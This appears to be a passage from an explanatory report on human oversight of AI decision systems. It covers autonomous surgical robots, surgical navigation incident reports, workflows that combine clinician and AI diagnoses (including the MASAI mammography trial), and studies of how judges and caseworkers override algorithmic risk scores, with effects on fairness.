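In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a system on recordings of people operating a da Vinci robot. Its task was to clip and cut the two tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body, which took 17 steps, but not to remove the whole organ. The system succeeded without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, which had been removed from pigs and had not been used in training.

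SRT-H consists of two AI models. Every three seconds, one uses recent camera images to choose an instruction in plain language, such as to grab the gallbladder. The other turns the instruction into movements. If the first model detects a mistake, it replaces the instruction with a correction, such as to move the left gripper closer. To train it to do this, the researchers deliberately put the robot in bad positions and demonstrated how to recover.

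The robot needed these corrections. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, it was once about to put a clip around both tubes, and at other times it missed its target or failed to grasp the gallbladder. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the model recognised whether a correction was needed with 95% accuracy but chose the right one only 70% of the time. The robot probably still succeeded because it could try again three seconds later.

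A surgeon could in principle give the same kind of instruction by voice, which would make it easier to intervene without taking over. Nobody did so in the eight tests, so the tests show what the robot can do but not how well a surgeon could supervise it. People still loaded clips and changed tools when the robot paused. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, and it did not have to deal with bleeding or a patient's breathing.

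Eight successes are too few to show that failures are rare. If the robot failed in 31% of operations, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Long procedures also require very reliable steps. If each of 17 steps independently succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete only 84% of operations.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robotic system on 849 recordings of a surgeon working with ordinary hand-held instruments. The robot then removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits, cutting the tissue with a high-frequency electric current (electrosurgery). It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds in each operation. A surgeon positioned the instruments first and could take back control at any moment.

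The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the robot which phase the operation was in. The researchers had built a model to identify the phase from video, but in the live animals it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In a simulator, the robot completed its approach to the tissue safely in 81% of attempts when it received the correct phase, and in 25% when it relied on the phase model. The surgeon thus gave the robot information it could not reliably work out itself, instead of waiting for it to fail.

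In the fourth rabbit, the robot's arm was in an awkward position when the robot took over. An automatic safety limit stopped the robot before it touched any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. This was easy for the surgeon because nothing had gone wrong in the animal yet. A robot that stopped after cutting an artery would leave the surgeon with a harder job and far less time. Yang and colleagues also warn that surgeons' basic skills may decline as robots do more of the work, which would make it harder for them to finish by hand.

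### When the robot or the guidance fails

A broken instrument is usually easy to notice, and the surgeon can often continue another way. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about robotic surgery that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. About three quarters described malfunctions, such as pieces of an instrument falling into the patient. The reports also included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The surgical team restarted the robot in 3.1% of events and switched to another surgical method in 7.3%.

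Navigation systems track the surgeon's instruments and show their position on a scan of the patient. The surgeon keeps full control of her movements but relies partly on the system to know where the instruments are. Misleading guidance is harder to notice than a problem with her movements, because she may go on working with steady hands in the wrong place.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, describes reports about one such system, TruDi. Ear, nose and throat surgeons use it in sinus operations, close to the brain and major arteries. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning. In the roughly three years TruDi had been on the market before then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least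 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

That is an increase from roughly three reports a year to 25. If a rise in operations explained the whole increase, surgeons would have had to use TruDi about nine times as often as before. That is possible for a new product, but the article gives no figures for its use. Publicity could also have made hospitals more likely to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

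The reports cannot show that AI caused the injuries. The FDA has not confirmed them and says they cannot be used alone to assign blame. Acclarent described the AI as a way to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points, while most of the alleged errors concerned the position of instruments. If TruDi showed the wrong position, the tracking or registration could be at fault instead of the AI. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed, but both lawsuits concern operations by the same surgeon. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

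To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with and without the AI features, and how many patients were injured in each group. They would also need recordings of where the display showed the instrument and where it actually was. The existing reports are still a useful warning because they point to a specific failure that engineers can test for.

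Recall figures allow a slightly better comparison. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI-based medical devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A recall can have many causes, but this pattern is consistent with manufacturers discovering faults in use that they could have found in earlier tests. Most AI devices can be sold without tests on patients.

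AI can also warn surgeons instead of giving them a position. In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon should expose the structures clearly before cutting, to avoid cutting the main bile duct by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Tools Across the Hepato-Pancreato-Biliary Surgical Pathway* describes a system that judged from video whether the surgeon had done this, with about 83% accuracy. It processed six images a second, so it would make about one wrong judgement a second. Designers would have to combine the judgements over time to produce a usable warning. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether surgeons who receive the warnings injure fewer patients.

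### The operating team as a check

Surgeons work with nurses, assistants and an anaesthetist, who can notice a mistake. Under the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, the team pauses to speak before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud, for example, who the patient is, which operation they are about to perform and whether the patient has received antibiotics.

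Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, comparing more than 3,700 patients before its introduction with more than 3,900 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control hospitals, so other improvements at the same time may have contributed. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

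Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller benefit in 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. Across more than 200,000 operations, the adjusted death rate was 0.71% in the three months before each hospital introduced the checklist and 0.65% in the three months after. Complications barely changed. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives in Ontario, but the data rule out a halving of deaths like the one in 2009.

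Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less to prevent. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested another reason, which was that the teams probably weren't really using the checklist, even though hospitals reported that they were. A team that only ticks the boxes hasn't checked anything, just like someone who approves an AI agent's command without reading it. In a trial that introduced the checklist to surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, which supports the view that it can work.

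Even a well-used checklist catches only some errors, such as the wrong patient or a missing antibiotic. Nobody stops the surgeon to confirm each cut. In a robotic operation, the team could check the registration during the pause before the first cut by touching a known point on the bone and comparing its position with the display. This would catch a misplaced boundary before the robot acts on it.

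### Surgeons, flight crews and reviewers compared

The table compares an airline crew and a person who reviews AI output with a surgeon who uses teleoperation or shared control. It describes typical arrangements, which vary between workplaces.

| | Surgeon | Flight crew | Reviewer of AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Moves the instrument continuously | Flies by hand or directs the autopilot | Accepts, changes or rejects a finished answer |
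| Feedback | Sees the tissue respond at once, but learns of some complications much later | Sees the aircraft respond within seconds | Often learns the outcome late or never |
| Training | Years of supervised operations, plus practice on the robot | Repeated simulator sessions and tests | Anything from specialist training to a short introduction |
| Time | Can often pause, but not during heavy bleeding | Minutes in some emergencies, seconds in others | Can usually reconsider, unless the caseload is too high |
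| Authority | Can stop the robot and finish another way | Can disconnect the autopilot, but must obey collision-avoidance instructions | May formally have the final say but face pressure to agree |
| Cross-checking | Team checks at set pauses and watches the patient | Second pilot checks throughout the flight | Often works alone |

Surgeons and pilots have advantages in almost every row of the table, so comparing them with reviewers cannot show which advantage matters most. They are also experts, while many reviewers in experiments were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so some of the apparent benefit of collaboration may come from skill.

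Skill seems to matter when the role stays the same. *Single-site robotic cholecystectomy* (Dughayli, Shimunov and colleagues, 2018) compared two surgeons who removed gallbladders with the same kind of robot. The surgeon with advanced experience of keyhole surgery had to abandon the robotic method in 4% of 102 operations, and the one with basic experience in three of 15 (20%). But 15 operations is a small sample, and the second surgeon had much less opportunity to learn the technique. Neither surgeon's patients had complications.

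The role also affects performance when the person stays the same. The same air traffic controllers were worse at noticing conflicts when they only monitored aircraft. Expertise alone was also not enough for the physicians in the heart-sound study, who could not control the AI and received no feedback on their answers.

Continuous control has the best support of the features in the table, because the air traffic study varied it directly. The evidence for feedback is weaker, since it comes mostly from comparisons between experiments. The checklist studies suggest that the benefit of cross-checking depends on whether people really do it. None of these studies varied training, time or authority while holding everything else constant.

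Surgical robots now allow a more direct test. Researchers could ask the same surgeons to teleoperate a robot in some simulated operations and supervise it in others, introduce identical faults in both, and count how many the surgeons catch in each. Surgeons can already either teleoperate or supervise the da Vinci robot that SRT-H controlled.

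## Dividing the work between expert and AI

Unlike a teleoperated robot, diagnostic software can often give a complete answer without a doctor. A hospital that has both doctors and software must decide which of them assesses each case, which answers first and who settles disagreements.

### Four workflows

| Workflow | What the expert sees | What the AI sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The case together with the AI's answer | The case | The expert |
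| Expert first | The case alone, then the AI's answer | The case, and sometimes the expert's answer | The expert, who may revise the first answer |
| Independent readings | The case alone | The case alone | A fixed rule, or another person if the two disagree |
| Deferral | Only the cases the AI hands over | Every case | The AI on the cases it keeps, the expert on the rest |

When the AI or the expert goes first, the expert has to combine the two opinions herself. When they judge a case independently, a rule or a third person combines their opinions. In *deferral*, the system decides some cases and hands the others to a person, which mostly avoids the need to combine opinions.

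### Who answers first

In the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who used it, according to epocrates. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more structured exchange would help in *From Tool to Teammate*. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticise both sets of diagnoses. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned whether the AI or the physician answered first in each session.

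| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, close to its median score of 89.5%, but the average is the fairer comparison here. Physicians improved in both workflows, which is augmentation, but neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, so there is no evidence of synergy.

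The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Their seven-point gain is the difference between those answers and the ones they gave after seeing it, so some of the gain could come from taking a second look at the case. Their scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial does not establish which order is better. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). These cases favoured early advice because the AI was usually right, which gave physicians good reason to follow it. With a less accurate AI, the result could reverse, because people also anchor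 on wrong advice.

Letting the physician answer first also affected the AI. Physicians in this group pasted their own answers into the conversation along with the case. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first and 3% when the AI had. The AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answer but did not reliably follow them. Designers could fix this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

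The wider clinical evidence also supports augmentation more clearly than synergy. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the extent of any synergy is uncertain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, describes work with language models as a promising way to improve clinical reasoning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found that researchers define effectiveness inconsistently, which makes results across this literature difficult to compare.

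### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) also investigated why a fairly accurate AI brought no average improvement in their study of 227 radiologists, described earlier. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

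Clinical history brought radiologists 4% closer to this standard, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions also changed their answers, so they were not ignoring it.

To see what went wrong, consider how a perfect reasoner would combine the two sources. She starts with the odds of disease based on her own reading. She then multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence, which is how much likelier its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if not. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with this ideal by estimating two weights, *b* and *d*:

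log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in a separate experiment, that people underweight AI advice.

Underweighting alone would make AI advice less useful but not harmful, because a radiologist who adjusts their assessment too little still adjusts it in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse by a second mistake, which they call *signal dependence neglect*. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so much of their evidence overlaps, but radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were entirely new information.

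Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction looks like evidence of disease because it is three times the usual rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise her estimate to about 50%. But her 40% already accounts for the shadow. If the AI usually predicts much more than 30% for sick patients with such a shadow, its prediction is evidence against disease, and she should have lowered her estimate.

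The researchers sorted radiologists' readings by comparing what the AI's prediction suggested by itself with what it really added to the radiologist's own reading:

| The prediction by itself, compared with what it added | Share of readings | Effect of showing it to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer to the experts' answer |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
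| Opposite direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The three effects almost cancel when weighted by their shares, which matches the lack of an average improvement. The pattern also fits the finding that confident predictions helped and uncertain ones hurt, because experts can most easily mistake an uncertain prediction for new evidence of disease.

This explanation depends on a statistical model of what radiologists knew before they saw the AI's prediction, which the researchers could only infer from the probabilities the radiologists reported. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which rules out the simple alternative that they only ever raise their estimates for fear of missing something. Results varied among radiologists, and 48% did better with the AI. These findings don't show how they would have performed after months of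 feedback.

### Letting a formula combine the answers

A formula can avoid both mistakes if it has enough past cases to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one that combined radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's predictions. It gave a patient with the condition a higher score than one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. This gain in accuracy is modest, but larger than the one radiologists achieved when they did the combining themselves.

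Even a simple majority vote among several people and several models can improve accuracy. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses from five language models with physicians' diagnoses for more than 2,000 written cases. The physicians' diagnoses were drawn from 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses submitted to an online project. Groups that mixed physicians and models were the most accurate. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this was because people and models made systematically different errors, so one could often compensate when the other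 failed.

Shi, Christ and colleagues, by contrast, found that rules for choosing between a human's answer and a model's answer recovered few of the available corrections. One difference is that those rules picked one of two answers, whereas the mixed groups pooled several. But hospitals rarely have several physicians to spare for one diagnosis, and the written cases did not include examining a patient or choosing a treatment.

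Independent readings also create disagreements that somebody has to settle. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of them with AI on 275,900 past cases. Accuracy was at least as good, and radiologists' workload fell by 30% to 45%. But the share of cases needing a further decision because the two readers disagreed rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. A simulation cannot show how well radiologists would settle those extra disagreements. If they simply sided with the AI, much of the value of an independent reading would be lost.

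### When to hand a case to the expert

Under deferral, the system has to estimate who would do better on each case. Let *a*(*x*) be the machine's expected accuracy on case *x*, *h*(*x*) the expert's, and *t* the cost of the expert's time divided by the cost of an error. The system should hand over the case when

*h*(*x*) − *t* > *a*(*x*)

If reading a case costs $10 and an error costs $500, *t* is 0.02, so the expert has to be over two percentage points more accurate than the machine to be worth consulting. The table applies this to 1,000 invented cases, sorted by the machine's confidence.

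| Machine's confidence | Cases | Machine's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 98% | 92% | Machine |
| Medium | 200 | 88% | 89% | Machine |
| Low | 100 | 60% | 80% | Expert |

The machine alone would get 92.2% of these cases right, and the expert alone 90.2%. With deferral, the two together get 94.2% right, and the expert reads only 100 cases. The expert would do slightly better than the machine on the medium-confidence cases, but not by enough to justify the time.

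All of the gain depends on the confidence score separating right answers from wrong ones. If the machine gave every case a confidence of 92%, the score would match its overall accuracy but would not show which answers were likely to be wrong. The system would have to pick the 100 cases for the expert at random, and accuracy would fall to 92.0%, because the expert is less accurate than the machine on an average case.

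Even with a good score, the expert never sees some of the machine's errors. The machine makes 78 errors in this example, and 38 of them are in cases it keeps. Low confidence also doesn't guarantee that the expert will do better. If an image is too blurred for the machine to read correctly, the expert may misread it too, and handing it over then takes up the expert's time without improving the result.

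Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for one finding on chest X-rays, cloudy areas in the lung. Each case could go to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction. They set the radiologist's time at $10 per case and varied the cost of missing the condition. When a miss cost less than about $100, the best policy left almost every case to the AI. As that cost rose, the share of cases involving a radiologist grew to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist did better without seeing the AI's prediction. A perfect reasoner would always want to see it, but the radiologists made mistakes in combining evidence, and training that corrected those mistakes would change the policy.

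Nobody has run this policy in a hospital. It applies to one finding at a time, and the AI dates from 2019. Radiologists who knew they received only the doubtful cases might also read them differently.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work, in which the AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram but never cleared one by itself. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this workflow or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

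The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read the 7% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with higher scores, but the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

The researchers hoped that a low score would discourage false alarms and a high score would make radiologists search harder. They were deliberately using the effect that makes people miss rare targets.

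| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists working with the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in recalls. In the first 80,000 women, the increase in detection had been about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI as they saw the results of follow-up tests, although chance could also explain a difference of this size.

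Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, those that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that the new workflow would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial did not establish that the rate of interval cancers fell, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases".

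The share of all cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant improvement, but this figure should be interpreted cautiously because most of the additional cancers found with AI were not matched by a fall in interval cancers during follow-up. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the rates in the table correspond to about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Of the remaining 65 or so, some would probably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm. Earlier detection is a plausible explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase. Results from the next round would help to show whether this explanation is right.

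MASAI compares two complete workflows, so it cannot show whether the gain came from the sorting, the visible scores or the marks. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists contributed. They did reject many of the AI's warnings, recalling only 39% of women in the top 1% of scores, although they were told to recall all of these women unless the finding was obviously false. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls, but an AI working alone could have used a stricter cut-off.

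Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both passed the trial's test of being no worse than two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the images, so their readings were independent. These figures suggest that the radiologist added some detections to the AI's, but a full comparison would also have to count false alarms.

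### Three ways to be in the loop

A workflow does not fully determine how people use an AI. In a field experiment, 244 management consultants worked on a business problem with GPT-4, using it however they liked. All of them were in the loop, because nothing went forward until the consultant submitted it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues analysed the consultants' conversations with the model and found three ways of working (*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, 2025).

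"Self-automators" gave the model the whole problem and accepted its answer with little change. "Centaurs" decided how to approach the problem and used the model for selected parts. "Cyborgs" questioned the model's answers and asked for revisions throughout. In the terms used for other systems, self-automators were nominal reviewers, while centaurs and cyborgs came closer to skilled collaboration.

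Randazzo and colleagues report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, cyborgs became better at working with AI, and self-automators developed neither skill. But the consultants chose how to work, so those who already knew or cared more about the task may have been more likely to stay involved. A single experiment also cannot show how their unaided skill would change over several years. Even so, an employer who checks only that a consultant approved the final document would record all three ways of working as the same human oversight.

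## What human discretion does to fairness

A person who overrides a machine can raise average accuracy and still treat one group worse than another. Fairness therefore depends on whose cases people override as well as how often.

### How overrides change a gap between groups

Suppose software advises officials on whom to release before trial, and recommends release for 70% of the people in each of two groups, A and B. Officials detain 5% of the people in group A whom the software would release, and 15% of those in group B. The release rates become 70% × 0.95 = 66.5% for group A and 70% × 0.85 = 59.5% for group B. The officials have created a gap of seven percentage points that was absent from the software's recommendations, even though they accepted at least 85% of its release recommendations in each group.

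Officials can also release people whom the software would detain. If the software recommends release for a share *r* of a group, and officials reverse a share *p* of those releases and a share *q* of the recommended detentions, the group's release rate is

*r*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*q*

The same mechanism can shrink a gap that the software would have produced:

| Software would release | What officials change | Officials release | Gap before and after |
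|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of A, 70% of B | Detain 5% of A's recommended releases and 15% of B's | 66.5% of A, 59.5% of B | 0, then 7 points |
| 70% of A, 60% of B | Detain 15% of A's recommended releases and 5% of B's | 59.5% of A, 57.0% of B | 10, then 2.5 points |
| 70% of A, 60% of B | Release 20% of B's recommended detentions | 70.0% of A, 68.0% of B | 10, then 2 points |

The size of a gap does not show who gained or lost. The last two rows end with similar gaps, but officials reach one by detaining more people from both groups and the other by releasing more people from group B.

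People can override an automated system more often for one group than for another without intending to discriminate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges that compared those who performed well with those who performed badly. The weaker judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct. If defendants in one group are more likely to have out-of-state addresses, a judge with this habit will override recommendations to release them more often.

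### Bail in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Money bail requires a defendant to deposit money to leave jail. Judges had already been seeing defendants' risk levels for years, and the calculation of the scores did not change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) measured the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants who newly qualified for it with high-risk defendants, who did not, using data on about 142,000 cases.

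The recommendation made judges more lenient towards both groups, but decisions without money bail rose more for white defendants (17.5 percentage points) than for Black defendants (9.4 points). Before the change, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races similarly. Afterwards, white defendants in this range were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, even though the recommendation was the same for everyone in it.

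Albright also calculated that if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference appears to come from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges trusting the recommendation less when the defendant was Black. When Albright allowed for differences in how each judge responded to the policy, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less for all their defendants. A judge's response was about 4 points weaker for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in their caseload.

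Suppose one judge reverses 5% of recommended releases and another reverses 20%, and both ignore race. If the lenient judge hears 80% of group A's cases and 20% of group B's, and the strict judge hears the rest, together they reverse 8% of group A's releases and 17% of group B's. Neither judge's own record would show a difference between the groups.

Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges may expect less protection in racially mixed places. This explanation fits the pattern, but others are possible. The link between a judge's caseload and response was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county was rural, so something else about urban courts may have mattered. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), estimates the recommendation's overall effect on borderline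 cases at 30% to 40% instead of 50%, because some judges had not consulted risk levels until the new policy directed them to.

Judges' discretion also limited the reform's effect. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

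### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders ineligible for a score as a control group. Judges took the scores into account but diverted offenders in only 44% of the cases where diversion was recommended.

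Age counted heavily in the score. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added nine. Strict use of the score would have sent many more young people to jail or prison, and judges largely prevented this. Stevenson and Doleac compared the actual change in incarceration with a simulation in which judges complied every time:

| Change in the likelihood of incarceration | What happened | Simulation with full compliance |
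|---|---|---|
| Defendants under 23, relative to older ones | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Black defendants, relative to white ones | No detectable change | 3.7 points higher |

The simulated racial difference lost statistical significance when the researchers assumed that some diverted offenders would serve a short jail sentence instead of no jail time. The result for young people held under every assumption they tried.

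The researchers detected no statewide change in racial disparities but could not rule out a moderate one. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Higher risk scores explain part of this increase. Discretion explains another part, because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores. Across the state, judges diverted high-risk Black defendants about three percentage points less often than comparable white defendants.

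The same judges therefore used their discretion in ways that protected one disadvantaged group and, at least in some courts, harmed another. They may have had a principled reason for protecting the young, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The policy did not detectably improve public safety. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

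### A randomised trial of bail advice

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare periods or types of case, so other changes could have affected their results. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomizing whether the judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a *signature bond*, which releases a defendant without a deposit.

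Judging whether the recommendations helped is difficult because nobody can observe how a defendant who faced cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the random assignment to get around this. Count it as an error when the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends, or requires cash bail from someone who would not have offended without it. As shares of all defendants, the error rate is

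(signature bond, offended) + (would not offend on a signature bond) − (signature bond, did not offend)

The last two terms together give the share of defendants who faced cash bail unnecessarily. Only the middle term is unobservable, and it should be the same whether or not the judge saw the recommendation, because defendants were assigned to the two sets at random. It cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other, so they can estimate the difference without knowing either rate.

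The difference was close to zero. Seeing the recommendation changed how often the judge agreed with it, but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The published counts show how the decisions compared:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Software recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
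| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond where the software recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Cash bail where the software recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge, who had the final say, was more lenient than the software. On this evidence, that leniency was right, because following the software's recommendations in every case would have increased errors, particularly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended.

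*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found that showing the judge the assessment had no substantial effect on racial differences in decisions. It also found suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The assessment used neither race nor gender as an input, so leaving a characteristic out of the software does not guarantee that people will respond to its output in the same way for everyone.

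### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The best evidence that discretion can narrow a gap comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate, or *screen in*, the family. Since 2016, workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that software calculates from public records.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault that had caused the software to display some wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions on calls with correct and incorrect displayed scores. Workers generally responded to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

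Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions and interviewed workers. They estimated that the software alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they assessed each family's situation more broadly and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

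These workers had the advantage of hearing the allegation itself, whereas the software's score came from administrative records. A worker who hears that a child is in no immediate danger has some basis for doubting a high score, but reviewers in many laboratory experiments have no such basis.

The study compared workers who used the tool with the tool alone, so it does not show whether introducing the tool made the workers' decisions more or less equal than before. A smaller gap could also come with worse decisions if workers ignored real danger to some Black children, and the study's findings on accuracy were less clear than those on disparity.

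### When the advice is biased

Experiments can measure how much of a known bias in advice reaches people's final decisions. Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again. *Man and machine* reports that participants with algorithmic recommendations were more accurate than those without, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. Green and Chen also found that the risk scores led participants to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones, a pattern they called *disparate interactions*. Average accuracy can evidently improve even when people use the advice differently depending on a defendant's race. The participants were not judges and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the size of the effect in a real court could be quite different.

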